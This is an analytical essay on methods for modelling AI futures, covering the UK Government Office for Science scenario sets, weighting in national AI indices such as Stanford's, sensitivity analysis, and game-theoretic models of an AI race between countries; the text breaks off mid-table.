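The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), produced in 2023, began with 27 uncertainties. Whereas CFG discarded variables, the British team grouped them into five broad uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. Each had two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. The team then compared the outcomes in pairs and eliminated the combinations it found particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these to help choose the final five scenarios.

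Grouping keeps all the variables, but it fixes the relationships within each group. The "open access" outcome combined many small developers, low computing requirements and an unconstrained supply of chips and data. A world with many open-source developers and scarce chips did not fit either end of the scale.

The pairwise check saved no work here, since five yes-or-no variables have 40 pairs of values but only 32 full combinations. It can still be useful because it makes people give reasons. But the office's account of its method gives only the totals, not the pairs that failed, so outsiders cannot check those reasons as they can check CFG's.

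Another problem is that the vote could not ensure a diverse set. The office wanted five scenarios that were diverse as well as interesting, but the five most popular of the thirteen candidates might resemble one another. The office says only that the vote helped to identify the final five, so the team may have adjusted the result.

The Government Office for Science acknowledged that its two-outcome scales were "an unrealistically binary simplification", which it needed to reach a manageable number. It also acknowledged that it might have missed some evidence because it worked quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It left out new UK government policies so that departments could test their own against the scenarios. Britain is therefore not an actor in the model, which makes sense because the British policymakers using it supply Britain's moves.

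The office also deliberately left out largely benign futures, because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would need government action, and the scenarios included no such action. When researchers discussed the five scenarios with members of the public, participants ranked safety above capability and found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. The researchers did not show them more optimistic scenarios, so it is unclear whether they would have reacted the same way to those.

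### The 2026 revision

By 2026 part of the original scale was out of date. In 2023 the low end of capability was AI limited to "call and response" under human supervision, which experts had included as an extreme but plausible outcome for 2030. Within three years, AI agents were completing long tasks on their own, so that outcome was no longer possible.

For the new edition, the Government Office for Science scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5 and made two substantial changes to the list after peer review. It made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, because adoption had covered both how widely people use AI and how AI affects jobs. It also moved constraints such as chips and data from the access uncertainty to the capability uncertainty, because they affect capability more directly.

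Six uncertainties with five possible scores have 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. The office does not give that number or report a new shortlist. A complete pairwise check would have taken 375 judgements, which is tedious but possible. The five published scenarios have these scores:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
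| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores describe positions within the range that the office now considers plausible. A capability of 1 still means that AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. It would be a mistake to compare these scores directly with those from 2023. (There is also a small inconsistency: an annex says that the office raised the access score of Slow Burn from 1 to 2, but the scenario itself has a 3.)

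Making labour displacement a separate uncertainty seems to have been a good decision. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI, but it mostly helps workers in the first and mostly replaces them in the second. CFG had dropped job loss from its list because it thought the autonomy of AI systems would largely determine it. The British scores are assumptions, so they cannot show that CFG was wrong. But economists do not know whether AI will mainly complement or replace workers, and a list without labour displacement cannot represent that uncertainty.

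The new variable is not independent of the others either. The office's glossary says the scales should be independent, but an annex describes how they affect one another. For example, people give secure AI systems more autonomy, so better security can lead to more job losses.

The revision also left no scenario that combines the most capable AI with reasonable security or with low adoption. The 2023 set had two scenarios with a capability score of 5, one in which AI was unsafe and little used (safety 1, use 2) and one in which it was fairly safe and very widely used (safety 4, use 5). The office thought these scenarios overlapped and merged them into Take-Off, which scores 1 for security and 4 for adoption.

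The Government Office for Science acknowledges one limitation, which is that its scenarios generally assume people use AI more as it becomes more capable, although restricted access, laws or slow organisations could prevent this. The missing combination with good security matters at least as much. If a policy fails in Take-Off, the cause might be that AI outperforms human experts or that it has escaped human control. Each problem would need a different response, and the five scenarios do not help to tell them apart. Departments can write their own variants, but they would first have to notice that one was missing.

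In exchange, the office added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It lists as further limitations that the scenarios do not focus on effects such as loneliness and job quality, and that shortages of energy, data or computing power might prove important in many futures. It also notes that public trust has no scale of its own, though it could be among the most important influences on adoption.

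### Is judgement good enough?

The best argument for cutting a list by judgement is that people can only use a few scenarios. A policy team can discuss five futures in a day, but not 210 or 15,625. Both projects also say their scenarios are not predictions. CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided against it, and the British office gave none. A set of scenarios for testing policies has to include the futures in which a policy would fail, but it does not have to be complete or representative.

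*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects the criteria that scenario planners commonly use. Each scenario should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision and challenging, and the scenarios should differ structurally from one another. Plausible means only that the scenario could happen. These criteria allow planners to leave out a scenario because it is harmless.

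This defends the scenarios as test cases, but it does not justify general conclusions about the future, and both projects come close to drawing some. One of the main takeaways in Centre for Future Generations is that non-disruptive scenarios are "unlikely", although the project gave no likelihoods. Government Office for Science lists themes that recur in most or all of its futures and warns readers not to treat them as predictions. Yet under one of these themes, it expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated, although many companies and countries compete in that market in one of its futures, Open Frontier.

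A theme can recur in five scenarios simply because of how people chose the scenarios. CFG deliberately left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models cause no large-scale misuse, so if misuse follows the release of such models in its scenarios, that is not evidence that release usually leads to misuse.

Some evidence also suggests that experts overlook important futures. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, examined a widely used set of climate scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They found that its four main storylines varied widely in internal consistency, and that the set underrepresented one kind of future with very high carbon emissions, which policymakers preparing for climate change would presumably have wanted to see more of.

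Schweizer and Kriegler used a method called *cross-impact balance*. Experts judge how strongly each value of one variable promotes or hinders each value of another, and a computer adds up these influences for every combination. Suppose a scenario includes a contained rivalry between the US and China, but its other values together give a contained rivalry a score of −1 and an escalating one +3. The scenario is unstable because those other values, on balance, favour escalation. For CFG's nine variables, experts would have to make 288 such judgements.

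This can shorten a list dramatically. Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) describes a model of the world in 2040 with 11 variables and 4.05 million combinations, very few of which are stable. But stability may be the wrong test for an AI race. The method looks for conditions that could persist, and an unstable combination might still last long enough for a war to start. The judgements also still come from experts, and the computer only ensures that they are applied consistently.

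Abdelwahed and colleagues criticise workshops for producing only three to five stories, being vulnerable to the experts' biases and being impractical to repeat whenever conditions change. In their program, Polyscene, the modeller writes down which events are possible and what each requires. The program then finds every outcome the actors could reach within a fixed number of events, and gives a sequence of events leading to each one. A morphological analysis does not provide these sequences.

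In one test, Polyscene started from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed five events. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible combinations of wars. Across the program's eight scenarios, five of the 15 pairs went to war, including all three that did so over the next five years. Five pairs picked at random would include all three only about 2 per cent of the time, so the result is better than chance. It is less clear that the program did better than an informed newspaper reader would have done in 2021. Its developers also already knew which wars had happened when they wrote the rules. In a second test, on shipping through the Suez Canal, the program found both the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but missed the production stops of January 2024.

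## Giving the variables weights

The scenario sets from CFG and the UK's Government Office for Science need no weights, because nobody adds up the values in a scenario. A modeller who wants a single number, such as the chance of a crisis or a country's overall strength in AI, does need them. The usual tool is a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a score on one variable and each w is that variable's weight. The weights normally add up to 1, which keeps the total on the same scale as the scores.

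Suppose a ministry wants to know whether State A or State B is stronger in AI. It scores each state out of 100 on compute (the computing power available for AI), deployment (how widely companies and public bodies use AI) and talent.

| | Compute | Deployment | Talent | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 90 | 40 | 70 | 66.7 | 74.0 |
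| State B | 50 | 90 | 65 | 68.3 | 62.5 |

State B is slightly ahead of State A when all the variables have equal weights, but A is far ahead when compute gets half the weight, even though neither state has changed. This change in order is called a *rank reversal*.

A much smaller change in the weights would also have put State A ahead. If talent keeps its third, A overtakes B once the weight on compute rises from 33.3 to about 35.2 per cent at the expense of deployment, and I doubt any expert could distinguish between those two weights. If the ministry drew its weights at random, with every combination equally likely, A would lead in 49.5 per cent of draws. The order stays the same under any set of positive weights only when one state is ahead on every variable.

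Weights work like exchange rates between variables. If compute has a weight of 0.5 and deployment 0.2, one extra point of compute makes up for 2.5 points of deployment. An expert who would call compute "very important" might reject that trade. A weighted sum also lets strength in one area make up for any weakness elsewhere, so under these weights a state with no AI talent at all could score 70. A modeller who finds this absurd can instead multiply the three scores and take the cube root. That gives A 63.2 and B 66.4, which nearly doubles B's narrow lead because multiplication penalises A's poor deployment.

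### Where weights come from

Equal weights require neither data nor experts, and they look impartial. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which covers 174 countries, is a simple average of four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital, technological innovation and legal frameworks. But the effect of equal weights depends on how the modeller divides the list. If the ministry splits compute into chips and data centres, and each state gets its old compute score on both, compute makes up half of the total. State A then wins by 72.5 to 63.8.

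Expert judgement requires people who understand the trade-offs and a way to combine their answers. For the 2024 edition of Stanford University's country ranking, four senior team members each allocated weights, and the team used the medians (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*). This is quick and transparent, but a median can hide a disagreement. Brundage and Kreps, for example, disagree about whether haste in an AI race is dangerous. If one expert weighted haste at 0.2 and another at −0.2, the median would be zero, and haste would drop out of the model even though both experts think it matters.

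Statistical methods for setting weights come in two different kinds. The first, factor analysis, needs only the variables' scores. It looks for a common pattern in how the variables rise and fall together across countries, and gives more weight to those that follow it closely. Huawei's *GDII Methodology* uses it to weight the seven pillars of an index of digital development, and the weights range from 10 per cent for energy to 25 per cent for data transfer. However, a variable can follow the common pattern without having much effect on anything. Rich countries tend to have fast internet, many graduates and many patents, so these variables would probably all get high weights, while secrecy might get almost no weight even if it caused wars.

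A model of crises needs regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce past outcomes. This requires a fair number of cases where the outcome happened and a fair number where it did not. If the outcome has never occurred, there is almost nothing to fit the weights to.

The invented crisis model shows why. Suppose states A and B race for ten years without a crisis, with closeness at 0.6, secrecy at 0.8 and haste at 0.5 throughout. The original weights implied a 25.6 per cent chance of a crisis each year, which makes ten quiet years 5.2 per cent likely. Swapping the weights on closeness and secrecy raised the yearly chance to 27.2 per cent, which makes ten quiet years 4.2 per cent likely, so the evidence hardly distinguishes the two sets of weights. A model in which the 40 per cent parameter is close to zero fits better than both, and it fits equally well whatever the weights are. Adding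 quiet years with different values of closeness and secrecy would not help, because a parameter of zero fits every quiet year perfectly. The quiet decade is evidence against a very high yearly risk, but it doesn't show which variable the risk comes from.

A modeller can fit the weights to near misses instead of real crises, but the results apply to crises only if both have the same causes.

The last option is to let users set the weights. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, the public website for the ranking, has default weights that users can change. This suits questions of value, because a finance ministry and a defence ministry want different things from AI and experts can't settle what either should want. It doesn't suit the crisis model, where a weight is a claim about cause and effect that is either roughly right or wrong. Users can also keep adjusting the weights until their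 favourite country ranks first.

### Stanford's ranking of countries

Stanford's 2024 method paper is the best place to see real weights because it lists them all. It covers 36 countries and 42 indicators, which the team grouped into eight pillars. Research and development gets 28.6 per cent of the total, the economy 22.9, infrastructure 17.1, and policy and governance 11.4. Responsible AI, education and public opinion get 5.7 each, and diversity gets 2.9.

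These weights reflect data coverage as well as importance. The experts considered education and responsible AI relatively important, but the Stanford team gave both pillars low weights (5.7 per cent for education) because the data covered some countries much better than others. That is a sensible precaution, since bad data with a high weight would distort the ranking.

Each indicator also has a weight within its pillar. Multiplying the two weights gives the indicator's share of the whole index:

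| Indicator | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Computing capacity of supercomputers | 4.6% |
| Having a national AI strategy | 4.4% |
| Internet speed | 3.7% |
| Notable machine-learning models | 3.7% |
| Private investment in AI | 3.6% |
| Gender balance of AI talent | 2.9% |
| Sentiment of social media posts about AI | 2.2% |
| Number of foundation models (large general-purpose models) | 1.2% |

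So publishing a national strategy counts for more than attracting all the private AI investment in the world, and positive posts count for almost twice as much as foundation models. Probably nobody intended this. It can easily happen when people set weights for pillars and indicators separately, because each indicator in a pillar with few indicators gets a larger share of that pillar's weight.

The US came first for 2023 with 70.06 points, ahead of China with 40.17 and the UK with 27.21. Changing the weights would not easily move the US from first place. Stanford also publishes three narrower indices, for innovation, economic competitiveness, and policy and public engagement, and the US leads all three, so any weighted average of them would also put it first. Putting China ahead would take a strange choice of indicators, such as counting only patents and publications, where China led.

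Fattorini and colleagues warn that slight changes in the weights can significantly affect the ranks of countries in the middle of the list. The United Arab Emirates was fifth with 22.72 points and France sixth with 22.54. If France's score relative to the Emirates were 20 points higher on policy than on the economy, moving one percentage point of weight from the economy to policy would gain France 0.2 points on the Emirates, enough to swap the two. Larger changes in the weights can move countries much further. Belgium is third in the policy index and Luxembourg third in the economic one, but neither is in the overall top ten.

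Dividing by population has an even bigger effect, though it doesn't change the weights. Luxembourg then comes first, Singapore second and the US third. Which version is better depends on the question. A military rival cares about a country's total computing power, whereas a government comparing its schools or start-up policies with other countries' would want figures per person.

### When the list changes

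In November 2025 Stanford released a new edition with data up to 2024. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025) describe a "streamlined indicator set" in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*. According to AI Spectrum India, the scores now use 23 indicators in seven pillars, although Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* still gives the old total of 42. The figure of 23 fits Stanford's description better.

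The US scored 78.60 in this edition, China 36.95 and India 21.59. The previous edition ranked India fourth in 2023, but C4S Courses, an Indian course provider, presents India's third place as a jump from seventh that year. If both figures are right, most of the jump comes from Stanford's revision of its method, which retroactively lowered India's 2023 rank.

The Observer's Global AI Index ranks India very differently. The 2025 ranking is the sixth edition, according to Comland's *Global AI Index 2025*. It covers 93 countries with 108 indicators, according to Taiwan News, and the US and China again come first and second. Singapore is third, and India ranks below Taiwan, which is 16th. Comland attributes Singapore's position partly to intensity, meaning how much AI activity a country has for its size, and such a measure would lower the score of a country as populous as India. For an earlier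 edition with 143 indicators, HIIT's *Finland is going up in the Global AI Index* reports that the publishers set the weights after consulting experts. Fattorini and colleagues note that the index's data are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation as they can with Stanford's.

The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state body, publishes its own ranking, which compares 46 countries on 41 indicators. Its 2026 edition gives the US 78.44 points and China 60.49, as 刘 reported in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (2026). For 2024, the latest year that both rankings cover, the American lead is 19.96 points in the Chinese index and 41.65 in Stanford's. Each ranking is thus more favourable to its publisher's own country, though this may be a coincidence. Between 2023 and 2024, the lead shrank by about two points in the Chinese index but grew by almost twelve in Stanford's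 successive editions. Stanford had changed its indicators in between, and the two institutions may also scale their data differently, so the weights are only part of the explanation.

All three rankings agree on the order of the top two, but in a model of a race the size of the lead matters more. Suppose a modeller with no better data sets closeness in the crisis model to China's score divided by America's. In the latest editions, closeness is 0.47 using Stanford's index and 0.77 using the Chinese one. If secrecy and haste stay at 0.8 and 0.5, the chance of a crisis is 23 per cent with Stanford's index and 29 per cent with the Chinese one. The choice of index changes the result by as much as the inspections did in the original example.

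Indicators can also be reported separately, without weights. EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026) compares the European Union with the US on one indicator at a time. The EU stands at 113 per cent of the American level for the share of graduates in science and technology, 101 per cent for business use of AI, and 5 per cent for AI chips per person. A combined score with nine-tenths of the weight on graduates and one-tenth on chips would put the EU slightly ahead of the US. Reversing the weights would put it at 16 per cent of the American level. The separate figures are more useful to a policymaker than either total, because they show what the EU lacks.

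### Checking an index

The standard guide to building such totals is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008. It advises developers to start by clearly defining what they want to measure, and to examine how the indicators relate to one another before choosing any weights. They should then test the choices they could have made differently: which indicators to include, how to fill gaps in the data, how to put different units on one scale, and how to weight and combine the scores. Above all, they should vary these choices together, over many runs, and report the range of ranks each country gets, because it is misleading to rank a country eighth if its position varies from fourth to fourteenth.

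Stanford's 2024 index shows why these checks matter. Four of its indicators count journal and conference papers and their citations, so countries that publish a lot will probably do well on all four. Together, these indicators make up 11.8 per cent of the total weight, three times as much as notable models, although no single weight looks excessive.

If a country has no figure for an indicator, Stanford fills the gap with the median of all countries. This pulls countries with missing data towards the middle, which raises the scores of weak ones and lowers those of strong ones. Russia, Saudi Arabia and four others did not meet the team's threshold of 70 per cent coverage, but the team included them for their strategic importance and advises caution with their results. Fattorini and colleagues suggest that a future version could let users test different ways of filling the gaps.

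Scaling is easy to overlook because it seems technical. Stanford gives the best country on each indicator 100 points, the worst 0, and the others a score in proportion:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Private AI investment in 2023 was $67.2 billion in the US and $7.8 billion in China. If the lowest country had almost none, China scored about 12 out of 100, even though it ranked second in the world. If Stanford had scored countries by rank instead of by amount, China would have scored 97.

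This kind of scaling also makes every score depend on which countries are in the list, so removing one country can reverse the order of two others. Suppose an index gives equal weights to investment and the use of AI, and the list includes two middle powers, C and D. C invests $20 billion and scores 50 for use, while D invests $10 billion and scores 65. If the list also includes a superpower that invests $100 billion, and the lowest country invests nothing, C and D get 20 and 10 points for investment, and D leads by 37.5 to 35. Without the superpower, C is the largest investor, so C gets 100 points for investment and D gets 50, and C leads by 75 to 57.5.

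Stanford's 2024 edition of the index covered 36 countries but not Taiwan, although exports of semiconductor devices and parts had one of the highest weights. If Taiwan exports more of these than the top scorer does, adding it would lower every other exporter's score and might change how the other countries rank against each other.

### Which input causes the uncertainty?

Varying all the choices together produces a range of results. The next job is to work out which input is responsible for most of that range, and this is where *variance-based sensitivity analysis* comes in. Variance is a measure of spread: the average squared distance from the mean. For an outcome Y and an input X, the share of the variance due to X is

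Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

The expression E[Y|X] is the average outcome Y for a given value of X. For each value of X, the modeller holds X fixed, lets all the other inputs vary and takes the average of Y. If these averages differ a lot, X has a large effect of its own. The share is the variance of these averages divided by the total variance of Y, and it lies between 0 and 1.

The simplest example is Y = X₁ + X₂, where the two inputs are independent and every value within an input's range is equally likely. The variance of each input is the square of its range divided by 12. If both ranges are 1, each input contributes 1/12 to the variance of Y, a share of 50 per cent. If the modeller doubles the range of X₁ to 2, its contribution rises to 4/12 while that of X₂ stays at 1/12, so the share of X₁ rises to 80 per cent. The equation has not changed, so one unit of X₁ still has the same effect on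 Y as one unit of X₂.

An input's share of the variance depends on both how strongly it affects the outcome and how uncertain the modeller is about it. In the crisis model, closeness has a weight of 0.5, secrecy 0.3 and haste 0.2. If all three can be anywhere between 0 and 1, closeness accounts for 66 per cent of the variance, secrecy for 24 and haste for 11. If better intelligence then narrows closeness to between 0.5 and 0.7, its share falls to 7 per cent and secrecy's rises to 64. Closeness still affects the outcome as strongly as before, but the modeller is much less uncertain about it.

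This makes the method useful for deciding what to research next, but a poor guide to what matters most in the world. A percentage is close to meaningless without its ranges, as in the claim that an actor's identity explains 40 to 60 per cent of risk variance.

Many modellers use a cheaper test. They start from a baseline, change one input, note the result, put the input back and move on to the next. This works for a weighted sum, where each input has the same effect whatever the others are doing. It can fail badly when inputs interact. Suppose the chance of a crisis depends on speed and secrecy in the following way:

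| | Open race | Secret race |
|---|---|---|
| Slow race | 20% | 20% |
| Fast race | 10% | 30% |

Here Brundage would be right about secret races and Kreps about open ones. An analyst who starts from a slow, open race finds that speed lowers the risk by ten points, while one who starts from a slow, secret race finds that speed raises it by ten points. Both wrongly conclude that secrecy makes no difference, when it triples the risk in a fast race.

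Even the variance share can mislead here. If all four cases are equally likely, the average risk is 20 per cent in both slow and fast races, so speed's share is zero. Secrecy's share is 50 per cent, and the other half of the variance comes from the interaction between the two. Analysts therefore also calculate a *total share*, which includes an input's own effect and every interaction it takes part in. The total share is 50 per cent for speed and 100 per cent for secrecy. These add up to more than 100 per cent because both include the interaction.

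Varying one input at a time works less well as the number of inputs grows. If each input runs from 0 to 1 and the baseline is in the middle, every point tested lies within the largest ball that fits inside the space of possible combinations. That ball fills about half of the space with three inputs, but only 0.6 per cent with nine, the number of variables in CFG. The test never reaches the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once, and a catastrophe might well require such a combination.

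The simple formulas also assume that the inputs vary independently, but a close race may make states more secretive. The two variables then share part of the variance, and the modeller must either decide how to divide it between them or treat them as a group.

The full analysis also takes many more runs than the one-at-a-time test, which needs ten for nine inputs. A standard design for estimating both kinds of share draws perhaps 1,000 random combinations and needs 1,000 × (9 + 2), or 11,000 runs. A spreadsheet can do that in seconds, but an exercise with human players would take about 30 years at one session a day.

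## Game models of the race and a test with human players

The crisis model was a weighted sum, which doesn't calculate actors' choices, so the modeller supplied the company's haste as a number. A game model calculates such choices from the actors' payoffs. These payoffs affect the results much as weights affect a sum, and they need just as much evidence.

### RAND's two-country race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two identical countries. Each makes one choice without knowing the other's: it develops AI at a baseline pace, or it accelerates by giving less priority to reducing risks. Exactly one of them then builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each country decides as a single actor, and its companies follow. Four parameters describe everything else:

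- A is what the country that builds AGI first gains.
- B is what the other country gains, mainly by adopting the technology later. The difference A − B is the *first-mover advantage*.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is a cost that both countries bear if either of them accelerates. It stands for misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

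These give one country the following expected payoffs:

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). It also brings on the loss c, which neither country would otherwise bear, so accelerating is worthwhile only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

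Now suppose the rival accelerates. If a country keeps to the baseline, its chance of coming first falls from 0.5 to x, so it loses the same (0.5 − x)(A − B). But it bears the cost c whatever it does, so c doesn't affect the decision and accelerating is always better.

If (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, although both would be better off by c if both held back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. If c is larger, the race is a *coordination game*. Both countries holding back and both accelerating are then Nash equilibria, because neither country gains by changing its choice alone.

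With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the threshold is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. A cost of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 3 a coordination game:

| One country's payoff | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| It accelerates alone | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5.0 | 3.0 |

If the cost c is 1, a country with a cautious rival can raise its payoff from 6 to 6.6 by accelerating. If c is 3, accelerating would lower its payoff to 4.6, so the country stays cautious. But if the rival is already accelerating, joining in raises the country's payoff from 1.4 to 3, and this gain of 1.6 is the same whatever the value of c.

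The outcome of the coordination game thus depends on what each country expects of the other. A country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above 1.6/c, which is 94 per cent at a cost of 1.7, 53 per cent at a cost of 3 and 10 per cent at a cost of 16. *The Manhattan Trap* uses the same reasoning to argue that a treaty on superintelligence could work with imperfect verification. In its illustrative payoffs, two cooperating states get 10 each, two racing states get 1 each, and a state that races alone gets 2 while the other gets nothing. A state should then cooperate if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will.

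### Does a bigger catastrophe deter anyone?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion from similar components. In Tan's model, two players are already racing and each decides when to deploy its AGI. A catastrophe would hit both equally, so its size cancels out of the decision. A larger catastrophe therefore makes deployment worse for everyone without making anyone wait. This widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss.

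The two models differ less than they seem to. Tan assumes by default that the rival accelerates, which corresponds to the right-hand column of RAND's table, where c also cancels out. Abraham and colleagues also allow for the case where neither country has accelerated yet. Which description fits the US and China depends on what each government believes about the other, and neither model contains evidence on that.

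Tan's remedies also make sense in RAND's terms. If accelerating brought a private penalty of more than 1.6, keeping to the baseline would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A shared catastrophe would not have this effect, however large it was. Sharing the prize would help too, since raising B from 2 to 6 lowers the penalty threshold from 1.6 to 0.8. Governments can impose penalties on companies, but it is hard to see who would impose one on a superpower.

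Neither of RAND's options is a pause, because somebody builds AGI in every case. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, analyses a game in which each side can refuse to build. It assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good. If a disaster is d times as bad as winning is good, building while the other side pauses has a negative expected value once the chance of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + d), which is 10 per cent when d is 9.

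The post quotes an opponent of AI treaties who put the necessary chance of disaster "well north of 50%". That would be right only for someone who thinks the gain from victory is greater than the loss from disaster. Such people may exist. A commenter points out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will let them live for centuries could value victory very highly. The type of game therefore depends on the decision-makers' own values, which no government publishes.

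### How neutral is the model?

Abraham and colleagues describe their model as "mathematically neutral". This is accurate in one important respect, since the algebra does not determine whether c is above or below 1.6. Someone who fears China and someone who fears AGI can both use the formula and see that they disagree about c or A − B rather than about logic.

The label fits the structure of the model much less well. Abraham and colleagues list eleven assumptions that later work could change, and several of them determine what kind of game the countries are playing. The most important may be the rule for the shared cost. Both countries bear c in full as soon as one of them accelerates, even if the cautious one builds AGI first. With the same A, B and x, two other rules that seem at least as reasonable give different results:

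| Rule for the shared cost | Accelerating is always better | Best choice depends on the rival | Baseline is always better |
|---|---|---|---|
| c if either country accelerates (RAND) | c below 1.6 | c above 1.6 | never |
| Half of c for each country that accelerates | c below 3.2 | never | c above 3.2 |
| c only if the winner accelerated | c below 2.3 | c from 2.3 to 5.3 | c above 5.3 |

Under both alternatives, caution is the best choice even against a reckless rival if the catastrophe is large enough. The finding that mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium comes from RAND's cost rule, so a modeller who thinks a second reckless programme adds to the danger should not rely on that finding.

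The rule can also produce a game that Abraham and colleagues dismiss as unrealistic within their model. Suppose the cost is 1 if one country accelerates and 4 if both do. A country then does better by accelerating if its rival is cautious (6.6 against 6), but by holding back if its rival is reckless (3.4 against 2). This is the game of *chicken*, in which each side wants to do the opposite of the other. The policy advice changes because a country in chicken gains by convincing its rival that it will accelerate, rather than that it will hold back, as in a coordination game.

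Two more items on the list matter a good deal. The second country might do better than the first, for instance by copying at low cost, which Abraham and colleagues call "both plausible and significant". B would then exceed A, and keeping to the baseline would be best for any positive c. The countries might also assess the danger differently. If one puts c at 3 and the other at 1, the less worried country accelerates whatever the other does, and the more worried one then does better by accelerating too. Agreement among scientists in Washington would therefore not be enough to prevent a race, because Beijing would have to share their estimate and each government would have to know that the other did.

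The model is still useful because it is simple enough for a reader to change a rule and recalculate in a few minutes. But a model can be neutral only between positions that its structure can represent.

### Racing more than once

Governments revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each round has a probability p of ending without AGI. The countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress: C each if both keep to the baseline, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone.

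If each country sets its pace once and keeps it, mutual caution is an equilibrium when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With c = 1 and p = 0.9, the left side is 0.07. Even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, players stay cautious if caution earns slightly more per round than accelerating alone does. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round.

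That conclusion holds only if C is greater than F, which is doubtful because a country that moves faster will often have better products to sell along the way. If F is 0.5 above C, caution holds under the same formula only if the cost exceeds 6.1, compared with 1.6 in the one-round game. A distant AGI then makes cooperation harder, because the faster country collects its extra returns for longer.

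Countries can also react to each other. Under a *grim trigger* strategy, both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. The threat is credible because mutual acceleration is an equilibrium. Cooperation holds when

c + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

If all the interim returns are equal, the condition simplifies to c > (1 − p) × 1.6, or 0.16 when p is 0.9. The threshold is a tenth of its one-round value because a player who cheats has a head start for only one round, and AGI has only a 10 per cent chance of arriving in that round. In exchange for this brief advantage, the player makes the eventual AGI dangerous.

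This makes the speed of detection a separate variable. If the other country notices only after k rounds, the condition becomes c > (1 − pᵏ) × 1.6. A delay of six rounds raises the threshold to 0.75, and a delay of twelve raises it to 1.15. With a cost c of 1, an agreement would hold under the shorter delay but not the longer one. A fixed and known end date would be worse still. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so neither country has a reason for restraint in that round, or in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

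A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

### Skill, safety and enmity

The countries in RAND's model have only two speeds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an earlier model in which each of n teams chooses any safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance of a disaster is then 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

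A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In RAND's notation A would be 1 and B would be 1 − e, so enmity is another name for the first-mover advantage.

The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e. Against this, the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins are now riskier, which costs ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at

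s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. More skill relative to risk-taking makes the race safer, while more enmity and more teams make it more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own skill, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
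|---|---|---|---|
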